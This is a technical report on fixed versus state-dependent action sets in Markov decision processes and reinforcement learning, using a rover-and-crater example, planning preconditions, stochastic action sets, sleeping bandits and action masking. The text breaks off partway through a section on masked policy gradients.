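# Fixed and state-dependent action sets in reinforcement learning and planning

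## Decision problems and the two ways of listing available actions

In a sequential decision problem, an agent (such as a robot, a program or a warehouse manager) acts repeatedly, and each action affects both the immediate payoff and the situation in which the agent must act next. Operations researchers, control engineers and computer scientists usually model these problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). The theory dates from the 1940s and 1950s. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, trace its roots to work on inventory control, statistical sampling and games, and note that many experts consider Lloyd Shapley's paper on stochastic games the first study of the subject. Planning means computing good behaviour from a known model, while reinforcement learning means finding it by trial and error when the model is unknown.

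A model of a decision problem must specify which actions the agent can take in each situation. One convention uses the same list of actions in every situation, and the actions differ only in their value. The other gives each situation its own list, so an action available in one situation may be unavailable in another. The choice often affects only the notation, but it matters more when an action has irreversible consequences, because a model that penalises such an action can lead to different behaviour from a model that excludes it.

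### The parts of a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward, a number with expected value r(s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat this as a restriction on the state more than on the process, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

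Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the rate, and the agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, rewards far in the future count almost as much as immediate ones.

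A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards, and the Q-value of an action is the same sum when the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and its values satisfy an equation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

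V(s) = max over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here A(s) is the set of actions available in state s, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the bracket is the Q-value of a. The value of a state is the Q-value of its best action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, and in a finite problem with γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies them all. Once those values are known, the agent need only look one step ahead and take the action with the highest Q-value, since V already includes the later consequences.

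### A rover above a crater

For example, a rover works between a base and a ridge, with discount factor γ = 0.9. At Base it can stay (reward 1 per step) or climb to Ridge (reward 0). On Ridge it can survey (reward 2 per step), return to Base (reward 0), or descend to Slope (immediate reward 30). On Slope it can only slide into Crater, an absorbing state where the rover stays forever and collects no more reward. The designer forbids the rover from entering Crater, so the failure set, which is the set of forbidden states, contains only Crater. Slope is outside that set, but it is a dead end, a state from which failure is unavoidable.

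No transition involves chance, so the Bellman equations are short:

- V(Crater) = 0
- V(Slope) = 0 + 0.9 V(Crater) = 0
- V(Ridge) = max { 2 + 0.9 V(Ridge), 0.9 V(Base), 30 + 0.9 V(Slope) }
- V(Base) = max { 1 + 0.9 V(Base), 0.9 V(Ridge) }

Descending from Ridge is worth 30, since nothing follows it. Surveying forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Surveying n times and then descending is worth 20 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is largest at n = 0. So the best plan on Ridge is to descend immediately, and V(Ridge) = 30. At Base the best plan is to climb first, which gives V(Base) = 0.9 × 30 = 27.

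If we delete only "descend" from A(Ridge), the equation for Ridge loses its third term. Surveying forever becomes the best plan, and the values fall to 20 at Ridge and 18 at Base.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q-value, all actions | Q-value, no "descend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | stay | 1 | Base | 25.3 | 17.2 |
| Base | climb | 0 | Ridge | 27 | 18 |
| Ridge | survey | 2 | Ridge | 29 | 20 |
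| Ridge | return | 0 | Base | 24.3 | 16.2 |
| Ridge | descend | 30 | Slope | 30 | – |
| Slope | slide | 0 | Crater | 0 | 0 |
| Crater | do nothing | 0 | Crater | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, the optimal rover drives into the crater because the rewards do not include the designer's wish to keep it out, and at γ = 0.9 a reward of 30 now is worth more than surveying forever. Surveying forever is worth 2/(1 − γ), which exceeds 30 once γ exceeds 14/15, or about 0.933. At γ = 0.95 it is worth 40, so the optimal policy never chooses "descend" even though the action is still available. Deleting the action keeps the rover out of Crater at every value of γ, but at γ = 0.9 it lowers the optimal value by 10 units at Ridge and 9 at Base.

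### Whether the action set depends on the state

In the general definition it does. The single list is a special case, which many authors and most programmers adopt because it is convenient.

Feinberg and Shwartz define an MDP by a state space X, an action space A, a set A(x) of available actions for each state x, transition probabilities p and reward functions r. The action space is the ambient action set, the full list from which each A(x) is drawn. For the rover, it has seven actions, counting "do nothing" in Crater as one. Seven actions and four states make 28 pairs, but only the seven in the table are available. A policy may put probability only on actions in A(x), and the optimality equation takes its maximum over A(x) (strictly a supremum, since the set may be infinite). In their construction for general spaces, p and r are defined on all state-action pairs, so the model may contain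 values for unavailable actions, but no policy uses them.

Martin Puterman, whose earlier book is a standard reference in operations research, also uses state-dependent action sets. In *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, Puterman and Chan (2022) write A with a subscript s for the actions available in state s. They note that this set may be the same in every state, as in a queue of unlimited capacity, where the choice is always whether to admit the next job. If the queue had a limit, "admit" would be unavailable whenever it was full. They call a state "non-actionable" if its only action is to do nothing, which is the case for Crater. In Slope, the rover also has no choice, but it does move.

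The set of available actions depends only on the current state. A policy may use the whole history, so it can choose different actions in the same state after different pasts, but it must choose them from the same set. A rule such as "the rover may descend once a week" can therefore be written into the model only if the state includes the time since the last descent.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also use the general form, and their list of notation defines A(s) as the set of all actions available in state s. A footnote in the chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes" adds that, to simplify notation, they sometimes assume the same action set for every state and write it as A. Their examples use both forms. In a gridworld, an agent has the same four moves in every cell, and trying to move off the edge leaves it in place with a reward of −1. A robot that collects empty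 cans has A(high) = {search, wait} when its battery is well charged and A(low) = {search, wait, recharge} when it is not. The robot's Bellman equation therefore takes the maximum over two terms in the high state and three in the low state.

Much research in reinforcement learning starts from the simplified form. In *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction*, Jain, Fedus and colleagues (2019) study games in which the player types English commands. Their model has one action space, and their basic learning rule takes the maximum over all of it, although they stress that in any given situation most commands have no effect.

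Software follows the same pattern. Gymnasium is a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning environments. According to Farama Foundation's *Spaces*, every environment must have an action_space attribute. An environment with three actions declares a space of three numbers, once. Information about the current state is passed separately. The function that draws a random action accepts an optional mask, an array with a one for each action that may be drawn and a zero for each that may not. If the mask is all zeros, the function returns the first action in the space, according to Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.spaces.discrete*. Feinberg and Shwartz exclude this case from the mathematical theory by assuming that at least one policy exists, which means every A(x) has at least one member. A programmer who computes masks automatically needs to check for all-zero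 masks.

Gymnasium's Taxi environment supports both conventions. A taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and delivers them to one of four locations. Farama Foundation's *Taxi* explains that the same six actions exist in all 500 states. Driving into a wall leaves the taxi in place and earns the usual reward of −1 for the time step, while an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger earns −10. But after each step, the environment also returns a mask that marks the actions that would change the state. A programmer can ignore the mask and let the learner find the walls by trial and error, or apply it and work with a state-dependent set. Farama Foundation's *Tutorial* on masking for PettingZoo, a sister library for several agents, calls masking the more natural approach.

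Which convention is more natural depends a good deal on the level at which the modeller describes the actions. Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes examples of a robot arm whose actions are motor voltages and the can-collecting robot, whose actions are decisions about how to spend the next stretch of time. A controller can apply any voltage within range at any moment, so one set works in every state, whereas an action such as "pick up the can" makes sense only when a can is within reach. The same machine could therefore have a fixed action set in one model and a state-dependent one in another.

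### Preconditions in classical planning

Classical planning is the oldest branch of automated planning. It assumes a known starting state, actions without chance and, in place of rewards, a goal that the plan must reach. Planners in this tradition rarely store a list of actions for each state. A state is a set of facts, and an action comes with preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can use it, and effects, the facts that it adds or removes. The scheme goes back to STRIPS, an early planner from the Stanford Research Institute, and survives in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In this form the rover's risky action is:

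- **descend**
  - preconditions: at(Ridge)
  - removes: at(Ridge)
  - adds: at(Slope)

The action is applicable in every state where its preconditions hold, and only there:

A(s) = { a : every precondition of a is true in s }

The planner therefore keeps one global list of actions and derives each state's set from it by a test. This puts the ambient set and the state-dependent sets in a single notation. The gain is trivial for four states, but a problem with 50 yes-or-no facts has 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵, which is too many to write out A(s) for each by hand. Crater also needs no "do nothing" action, because the search backtracks and tries another branch if no action is applicable and the goal is unmet.

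Extra preconditions further restrict when an action is available. If the rover may descend only with a tether, or only with an operator's clearance, the designer adds tethered(rover) or cleared(descend) to the preconditions. The planner treats the new fact exactly as it treats at(Ridge). It cannot distinguish a physical requirement from a legal one, and it does not need to do so to find a plan.

A precondition tests only the current state, which limits its use for safety. "Descend" is unsafe because it leads to Crater two steps later, so a designer can rule it out with a precondition only after someone has worked out that every continuation from Slope ends in Crater. This is easy to see in a four-state example, but in larger problems the designer must compute the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy avoids failure forever (here Base and Ridge).

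### Why an action may be missing

An action can be absent from A(s) because it is impossible there, because a rule forbids it, or because its consequences are unacceptable. In all three cases, the Bellman equation omits the term for that action. But the designer needs different knowledge in each case, and mistakes have different effects.

"Slide" is impossible at Base because there is no slope, so there is no real transition for the model to describe. A designer who lists the action there anyway must invent one, as the gridworld does when a move off the edge leaves the agent in place. If the designer includes such an action by mistake, the usual result is a wasted step.

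A rule differs from a physical limit. Suppose the mission's operators close Slope to traffic on certain days. The rover can still drive there, so the transition to Slope still exists, but the rover lacks permission, which the operators can restore without any change in the terrain. If the model omits the rule, the rover may break it and collect its reward as usual. The distinction between rules and physics is less clear in board games, because a chess program contains no transition for an illegal move, whereas a human player can physically move any piece to any square.

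The third reason applies to "descend" in the original example. The action is possible and nobody has prohibited it as such, but Slope leads only to Crater. The reason for excluding the action therefore depends on other parts of the model and may no longer hold if they change. Suppose someone installs a winch that pulls the rover from Slope back to Ridge for a reward of 0. The rover could then descend for 30, ride back up and descend again, which makes Ridge worth 30/(1 − 0.81), or about 158. If the designer had deleted "descend" and never revisited the decision, the rover would be limited to 20. If the designer instead made the opposite error and kept the action when there was no winch, the rover would end up in the crater.

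In this report, an available action is one that the rules or physics of the problem allow in the current state. An admissible action is an available action that also meets a stated safety requirement, usually that the agent can still avoid failure afterwards. With no rule in force, "descend" is available on Ridge but inadmissible.

Designers also leave out actions merely because they are pointless. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the can-collecting robot has no "recharge" action when its battery is high, because recharging then "would always be foolish". Recharging would earn nothing and leave the battery high, while waiting would also leave it high and bring in some cans. Deleting an action that another action always beats changes no optimal value, so this omission is harmless, unlike the deletion of "descend".

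The same example includes an action that a cautious designer might have removed. If the robot searches with a low battery, the battery lasts through the search with probability β and otherwise runs flat. Sutton and Barto still include "search" in A(low) and give a reward of −3 each time the robot has to be rescued. A penalty is a natural way to handle this loss because the robot is recharged after a rescue and resumes work, whereas the rover has no one to rescue it.

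The calculation itself can also narrow the action set. For problems that maximise the long-run average reward per step, without discounting, Feinberg and Shwartz give a pair of optimality equations. The second maximises over a subset of A(x) that contains only the actions that preserve the best attainable average. On Ridge that average is 2, from surveying for ever. "Survey" and "return" both preserve it, since a rover at Base can always climb back. "Descend" drops it to 0, because a one-off reward of 30 adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps. The subset therefore excludes "descend", and the second equation never considers its reward. This exclusion follows from the averaging criterion alone and doesn't require anyone to declare Crater a failure.

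### Conflicting uses of "admissible", "feasible" and "valid"

The literature has no agreed words for these distinctions, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. "Admissible" is the worst case. For Jain and colleagues, an action a is admissible in state s if P(s | s, a) < 1, meaning that it may change the state of the game. Typing "take lettuce" in a room without lettuce is therefore inadmissible, though harmless. Because the player sees only text and has to guess the underlying state, Jain and colleagues extend the definition to histories, calling an action admissible after a history if it is admissible in at least one state that the history leaves possible. They took the term from earlier work by Zahavy and colleagues, where, they note, it meant an action that the learning algorithm has not ruled out.

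The text-game definition gives almost the reverse of the safety definition when applied to the rover. "Survey" always returns the rover to Ridge, so it is inadmissible, even though it is the best action that keeps the rover out of Crater. "Descend" changes the state, so it is admissible. Jain and colleagues assume that an action that doesn't change the state earns no reward. This is reasonable in a text adventure, but surveying earns 2 a step. Their filter will remove good actions in any problem where staying in the same state can be worthwhile.

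Feinberg and Shwartz use "feasible" in two senses within a single chapter. "Feasible actions" are the members of A(x), while a "feasible policy" is one that meets limits on several criteria at once. Whether a policy meets those limits depends on its whole course, and in general can't be determined by checking each action separately. "Valid" can also mislead. Farama Foundation's *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment* uses it for the actions that the Taxi mask allows, and recommends masks for keeping agents away from actions that "could be dangerous or impossible". The Taxi mask guards only against impossible actions, because it removes actions that would leave the state unchanged, and a dangerous action nearly always changes the state.

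## Converting between fixed and state-dependent action sets

To give the rover one fixed action list, a programmer has to specify what happens in the 21 unavailable state-action pairs. An unavailable action can do nothing, send the agent to a bad absorbing state, or have the same effect as some available action. Each conversion adds actions to states, so the programmer can use the same test for all three to check whether the optimal values stay the same.

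Let V be the optimal values of the original model, and suppose the programmer adds an action x in state s. Its Q-value is

q = r(s, x) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, x) V(s′)

Under the old values, the new Bellman equation for s takes the larger of q and V(s), since V(s) is the maximum of the old terms. If q is at most V(s), the old values still satisfy every equation, and because the solution is unique, they are also the optimal values of the new model. If q exceeds V(s), the agent gains by taking x once and then following the old optimal policy, so the value of s rises.

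### Unavailable actions that do nothing

Suppose x leaves the agent in s and pays a reward c. Then q = c + γV(s), which is at most V(s) exactly when

c ≤ (1 − γ) V(s)

Idling forever has value c/(1 − γ), so the condition means that this value must be no more than the best the agent can achieve with its real actions. If the two values are equal, the optimal values stay the same, but idling becomes an optimal policy too.

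For the rover at γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2.7 at Base, 3 on Ridge, and 0 on Slope and in Crater. An idle reward of 0 meets the condition everywhere. An idle reward of 1 meets it at Base and on Ridge but not on Slope, where idling forever would be worth 10. That error spreads to other states. For example, V(Ridge) rises from 30 to 30 + 0.9 × 10 = 39 because descending is now worth more. The condition must therefore hold in every state that gains an idle action.

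A programmer can also break the condition by blocking a move but still giving its reward. Suppose the operators forbid "descend", so that V(Ridge) is 20. When the rover tries to descend, the software holds it in place but still gives it the reward of 30. This exceeds the limit for c, which is 2, and a rover that keeps trying to descend collects a discounted total of 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300.

Conversion most often goes wrong in problems where actions have costs. Suppose a delivery robot is ten steps from its goal, every real action costs 1, and the episode ends when it arrives. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is −(1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1, or about −6.5. If invalid actions are added as free idle actions, the robot does better by choosing one forever, which scores 0, and never makes the delivery. Idling forever at a cost of c per step has value −10c, so an idle action must cost at least about 0.65 to prevent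 this.

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) formalizes a similar case. It calls an action "useless" in a state if its Q-value is at most 0 under every strategy, and proves that an agent can replace all such actions with doing nothing without lowering its expected reward. When every real action has negative reward and doing nothing has zero reward, every real action is useless by this definition.

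The exact condition depends on V(s), which the programmer usually doesn't know in advance, but setting c no higher than r_min, the lowest reward of any available action, is enough. Every policy earns at least r_min on each step, so V(s) is at least r_min/(1 − γ), and the condition follows. For the delivery robot, an invalid action would get a reward of −1, the same as a real one. The Taxi environment does this when the taxi drives into a wall.

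Without discounting (γ = 1), the delivery robot's idle action needs a negative reward. If the reward is 0, the old values still satisfy the Bellman equations, but the solution is no longer unique, and idling forever again gives a return of 0. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, idling also uses up a step, so the upper limit on the idle reward c is V(s) with the current number of steps left minus V(s) with one fewer.

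### Unavailable actions that lead to a bad absorbing state

Alternatively, x can move the agent to a new state where it stays forever, with reward c on this step and every later one. The Q-value of x is then c/(1 − γ), which is at most V(s) exactly when c ≤ (1 − γ)V(s), the same condition as before.

The two conversions differ in how much return the agent loses by choosing an invalid action once. If the action leaves the agent idle, the agent loses (1 − γ)V(s) − c compared with acting optimally. If it moves the agent to the absorbing state, the agent loses 1/(1 − γ) times as much, which is ten times at γ = 0.9. With "descend" forbidden and c = 0, an agent that makes one invalid choice on Ridge loses 2 if the action does nothing and all 20 if it ends the run.

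*Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games (Full Version)* (2020) uses this construction for games between two players, a Maximizer and a Minimizer, in which every state has a value between 0 and 1. A preprocessing step gives a second action to states that have only one. This action leads to a sink worth 0 in the Maximizer's states and to a target worth 1 in the Minimizer's. A short proof shows that the original action remains optimal. The added action must be bad for the player who chooses it, so the same sink can't serve both players. A value of 0 is the best possible outcome for the Minimizer.

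These conversions concern actions that have no real transition. A penalty is harder to set for an action that is possible but catastrophic, because the designer can't choose where that action leads.

### Unavailable actions that copy available ones

If x has the same reward and transition probabilities as an action already available in s, it also has the same Q-value, so adding it doesn't change the maximum. The optimal values therefore stay the same whatever the rewards are. On Slope, for example, all seven actions could mean "slide".

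This conversion creates duplicates, which are actions that lead to the same next state. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies them in deterministic environments. When an agent picks actions uniformly at random, outcomes with more duplicates come up more often. On Ridge, a rover choosing at random among its three available actions descends one time in three. If the programmer maps the four unavailable actions to "descend", it descends five times in seven. The paper also proves that a learner can detect duplicates from data if the policy that collected the data gives every action a non-zero probability. The learner estimates the probability that each action produced a given next state, and the actions with non-zero probability are duplicates of each other.

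Physical systems often contain such a mapping. *Sleeping Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) describes a robot whose low-level controller replaces infeasible commands, for instance with the closest feasible one. If feasibility depends only on the state, the agent can learn what each command actually does in each state. If feasibility varies within a state and the agent can't observe it, the replacement can lower the value of the best policy.

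In their example, an agent can reach its goal by a safe route that costs 2, or move at no cost to a halfway point. From there, "forward" leads to the goal at no cost, but it is available only with probability p at each step. An agent that can see when "forward" is unavailable waits at a cost of 1 per step. An agent that can't see this keeps trying, and the controller turns each failed attempt into a forced stop that costs 2. On average, "forward" is unavailable for (1 − p)/p steps before the agent can take it. At p = 0.5, the halfway route therefore costs an average of 1 for the informed agent and 2 for the uninformed one, which makes it no better than the safe route for the uninformed agent. This difference comes entirely from the higher cost of a forced stop, so if both kinds of stop cost 1, seeing the available set would save nothing here.

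### Availability that varies between visits

A standard MDP cannot represent an action set that differs between two visits to the same state. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) studies this case because it is common in online advertising, where an advertiser's budget may run out between two otherwise identical page views. In the paper's model, the environment draws a random set of available actions at each visit. The probabilities may depend on the current state but not on anything earlier, and the set is never empty.

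They illustrate the problem with two states. In the first, "Stay" keeps the agent there and "Go" moves it to the second, both with reward 1/2. In the second, "Down" is always available and returns the agent to the first state with reward 0. "Up" also returns it there, with reward 1, but is available only with probability p.

A simple approach is to compute Q-values as if every action were always available and then take the available action with the highest Q-value. Under that assumption, "Go" looks better than "Stay" because it leads to a reward of 1 on the following step. The agent therefore goes every time, and its expected rewards alternate between 1/2 and p, whereas staying earns 1/2 on every step. Over two steps, going earns an expected 1/2 + γp and staying earns 1/2 + γ/2, so the simple approach is suboptimal whenever p is below 0.5, at any positive discount factor.

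With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, staying forever is worth 5, while always going is worth (0.5 + 0.18)/(1 − 0.81), or about 3.6. The simple approach loses 28 per cent of the attainable value, although it estimates a value of about 7.4. The mistake occurs in the first state, where both actions are always available. In the second state, the simple approach correctly ranks "Up" above "Down". Checking availability when choosing an action can't fix the policy, because the error is in the value assigned to a future state.

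### The embedded and compressed models

One way to recover an ordinary MDP is to make the available set part of the state. Boutilier and colleagues call this the embedded model. A state is now a pair (s, A), where A is the set that the environment has drawn, and the agent must choose from A. If it takes action k, the next pair is (s′, A′) with probability

p(s′ | s, k) × P(A′ | s′)

where the second factor is the probability of drawing A′ in s′. The two-state example becomes a model with three states: the first state with both its actions, the second with "Up" and "Down", and the second with "Down" alone. Random availability has become ordinary state-dependent availability, and the programmer can then apply any of the earlier conversions.

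Including the available action set in the state can multiply the number of states by up to 2ᵐ, where m is the number of actions. With seven actions, the factor is up to 128. A shop with 100 products, each either in or out of stock, would have about 10³⁰ possible sets for each original state.

The compressed model keeps the original states and averages over the sets:

V(s) = average over A of { max over k in A of [ r(s, k) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, k) V(s′) ] }

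The maximum is inside the average because the agent sees the action set before it chooses. In the example with p = 0.2, the first state is worth 5. The second is worth 5.5 when "Up" is available and 4.5 when it isn't, so its average value is 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 4.7. "Go" therefore has a Q-value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.7 = 4.73, which is less than 5, so the agent correctly stays.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that this agreement holds in general. Averaging the embedded model's optimal values over the possible action sets in each state gives exactly the compressed model's optimal values. But an "action" in the compressed model is a rule that specifies a choice for every possible set. The number of these rules also grows exponentially, so the compressed model alone only moves the exponential growth from the states to the actions.

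### Why an ordered list is enough

The structure of the Q-values removes the explosion. In the embedded model, the Q-value of action k in the pair (s, A) is

Q = r(s, k) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, k) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the average value of s′ over the sets that the environment may draw there. The current set A appears nowhere on the right-hand side. Once the agent has taken k, the reward and the next state depend only on s and k, and the environment draws a new set in the next state without regard to the old one. The other actions affect whether k is the best choice, but not what k is worth.

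So if action j has a higher Q-value than action k in state s, it has the higher Q-value for every available set that contains both. An optimal policy needs only one ordered list of actions for each state, which Boutilier and colleagues call a decision list. The agent goes down the list and takes the first available action. With seven actions, each state needs a list of seven entries instead of a table covering all 127 non-empty sets.

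The list also makes planning practical when actions become available independently of one another. Suppose the Q-values in a state are 10, 6 and 1, and the corresponding actions are available with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 1. An agent that always takes the best available action takes the first half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so the state is worth 5 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 6.75. Calculating this takes one sort and one pass through the list, without enumerating the possible action sets. With a fixed discount factor, repeating the calculation across all states finds an optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the original model. If the probabilities are unknown but the planner can sample action sets, the number of samples it needs for a good approximation is polynomial in the number of actions.

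All of this depends on past action sets carrying no information about future ones. If a bridge that is closed today will probably still be closed tomorrow, finding it closed makes waiting beside it worse than taking a detour. The order of the remaining actions then changes with the set, so a single ranked list is no longer enough. One version of the "Canadian Traveller Problem" in route planning is an extreme case, because a road that the traveller finds closed stays closed for the whole trip.

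Boutilier and colleagues also tested their method on a road network in the San Francisco Bay Area. They varied the probability that one bridge was open, while every other road was open with probability 0.5. The traveller could always wait, for a fixed penalty. As the bridge became less reliable, the optimal policy spread traffic over more routes, and its expected travel time rose gradually. A policy computed as if all roads were open performed worse when the bridge was unreliable.

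### Learning with random action sets

Q-learning estimates Q-values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the last action towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Boutilier and colleagues modify this update by taking the maximum over only the actions that were available in the next state. Over many visits, these maxima average out to the value in the compressed model. The learner doesn't need to estimate the probabilities of the action sets, but its data must record which actions were available at each step. If it stores a separate estimate for every state-action pair, and the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes hold, the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1.

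Large problems need function approximation, in which many state-action pairs share parameters, as in a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) showed that restricting the maximum to available actions can then make the estimates diverge. Its example has a left state and a right state, with actions "left" and "right" that lead to those states. All rewards are 0, so the correct Q-values are 0. The approximator assigns θ₁ to "left" and θ₂ to "right" in the left state, and 2θ₁ and 2θ₂ in the right state. θ₁ starts at −2 and θ₂ at −5.

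Suppose the agent moves right and finds "left" unavailable when it arrives. The only remaining estimate in the right state is 2θ₂ = −10, so with γ = 1 the algorithm moves θ₂ from −5 towards −10. But the target changes by twice as much as θ₂, so if the algorithm keeps reusing this transition, θ₂ falls without limit. The same happens for any γ above 1/2. Ordinary Q-learning would use the higher estimate 2θ₁ = −4 as its target and settle at −4, which is also wrong but stable. The example proves that the guarantee fails, but repeating a single transition forever is artificial, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

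Chandak and colleagues instead propose policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. The policy gives each action a score and uses a mask to turn the scores of the available actions into probabilities. Under standard smoothness and step-size conditions, the gradient converges to zero with probability 1. This normally means the policy has reached a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

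Random sets also make the gradient estimates noisier, since a return may be high merely because good actions happened to be available. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected return given the state and the available set, reduces this noise. Although the baseline depends on the set, it introduces no bias because the agent doesn't choose the set. The paper's algorithm combines this baseline with a conventional one that depends only on the state, and adjusts their weights during training.

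They compared their methods with the modified Q-learning on three simulated tasks:

- route-finding in San Francisco, with a random starting point and a separate estimate for every state-action pair
- a maze in which a robot moves with 16 unreliable actuators pointing in different directions
- a synthetic shop that recommends items from 100 products to each user over five steps.

Each action was available with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across experiments. In route-finding, Q-learning did about as well as the new methods, with a slight edge across the range because it could safely reuse old data. In the maze and the shop, which needed function approximation, the policy gradient methods did significantly better across the range. At a probability of 0.8, Q-learning eventually caught up in the maze, with more variable results, but levelled off at a worse policy in the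 shop. The set-dependent baseline received a large weight only in the shop, where the return depends heavily on which products are in stock.

Chandak and colleagues sampled 1,000 parameter settings for each algorithm on each task, with 30 runs per setting, and reported the best one. The results therefore compare well-tuned algorithms, and a practitioner who can test only a few settings might see a different ranking.

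### Sleeping bandits

A bandit problem is a decision problem with one state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. In a sleeping bandit, some actions are unavailable in some rounds. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) places sleeping bandits between ordinary bandits and MDPs.

An agent that knows the average rewards can solve a sleeping bandit by taking the best available action, so research on sleeping bandits concentrates on learning. The Stay/Go example shows why the same rule fails in an MDP, where an action's value also depends on what will be available later. Sleeping-bandit research measures learning by regret, the value that an agent loses compared with a benchmark that knows the rewards. The best single action is a poor benchmark when that action is often unavailable. *Regret Bounds for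 Sleeping Experts and Bandits* (Kleinberg et al., 2010) instead uses the best ordering of the actions, which is a decision list for a single state.

How hard it is to learn with changing action sets depends on how the environment chooses them. *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (Saha, Gaillard and Valko, 2020) considers sets drawn at random and rewards chosen by an adversary. When the m actions become available independently, its efficient algorithm has regret of order √T after T rounds, compared with T^(2/3) for earlier efficient methods. For arbitrary distributions over sets, its bound is of order √(2ᵐT), which is exponential in the number of actions. For sets chosen by an adversary, *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (2024) measures regret separately against each action and narrows the gap between the known upper and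 lower bounds, which had differed by more than a factor of m.

Drago and colleagues extend these questions to MDPs that run in episodes of H steps. If the agent sees all the sets for an episode at its start, their algorithm eventually has the same order of regret as ordinary reinforcement learning, H√(SmT) up to logarithmic factors, for S states, m actions and T decisions. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, remove the requirement for a long run. They also allow an adversary to choose each episode's sets from a finite collection, at the price of a factor that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of its size. (They call the sets "admissible", but attach no safety condition to them.)

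Learning is harder if the agent sees each set only on reaching the state. When the current set can influence the next one, Drago and colleagues prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order √(T × 2^(m/2)). For 40 actions, the exponential factor multiplies √T by about 1,000. Decision lists fail under this dependence because an action's value depends on which other actions are available with it. When the sets are independent over time, their algorithm again achieves a regret bound of H√(SmT) for large enough T. But Chen and Zhang point out that the full bound also includes a fixed term proportional to 2ᵐ. With many actions, the guarantee may become informative only after an impractically long run.

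### What equal optimal values leave open

The equivalences in this section hold exactly for optimal values. Adding idle actions or a bad absorbing state preserves those values under the condition on c, and copying an available action always preserves them. The embedded and compressed models also agree exactly when past sets carry no information about future ones. These results don't guarantee that a learner will find the optimal policy equally fast in each version.

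The versions differ greatly for an untrained rover that picks actions at random. The table shows what happens to such a rover starting from Base, where only two of the seven actions, "stay" and "climb", are available.

| Treatment of unavailable actions | Condition for unchanged optimal values | Random rover starting at Base |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | none | climbs after 2 steps on average |
| Do nothing | c ≤ (1 − γ)V(s) | climbs after 7 steps on average |
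| Lead to a bad absorbing state | c ≤ (1 − γ)V(s) | climbs with probability 1/6, otherwise its run ends |
| Copy "stay" | none | climbs after 7 steps on average |
| Copy "climb" | none | climbs after about 1.2 steps on average |

A learner that stores every state-action pair separately must also estimate 28 Q-values in the fixed-set versions instead of seven, unless someone tells it which pairs are duplicates or invalid.

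Equal optimal values don't guarantee equal safety either. On Slope, the real rover can only slide into Crater. If the programmer adds idle actions with reward 0, the optimal values stay the same, but the modelled rover can now descend, collect its 30 and sit on Slope forever. Slope is then no longer a dead end in the model, so a safety analysis would classify "descend" as admissible, and the real rover would end up in the crater. A bad absorbing state causes the same error unless the designer adds it to the failure set, because the modelled rover could enter it to escape Crater. Copying "slide" adds no new transitions, so Slope remains a dead end.

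## Invalid actions in learning algorithms

Invalid actions can slow learning even when they leave the optimal policy unchanged, because the learner has to try them to find out they are worthless. Each attempt wastes a step and changes the learner's parameters. In a neural network, the same parameters also set action probabilities in many other states, including states where the action is valid.

Agents can waste a very large number of steps on invalid actions. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) studies a small real-time strategy game in which the agent, at each step, selects a unit by choosing a square on the map and gives it an order. On a 24×24 map, usually only two of the 576 squares hold a unit that the agent can command, so a random choice is right about once in 288 attempts. A game lasts at most 200 steps, so an untrained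 agent selects a usable unit less than once per game on average, and it must also choose a suitable order and direction.

### How a mask changes the gradient

A mask prevents the agent from attempting invalid actions, and in a policy gradient method it also changes what the agent learns from each choice. Huang and Ontañón show this with a policy over four actions.

The policy has one adjustable score, or logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

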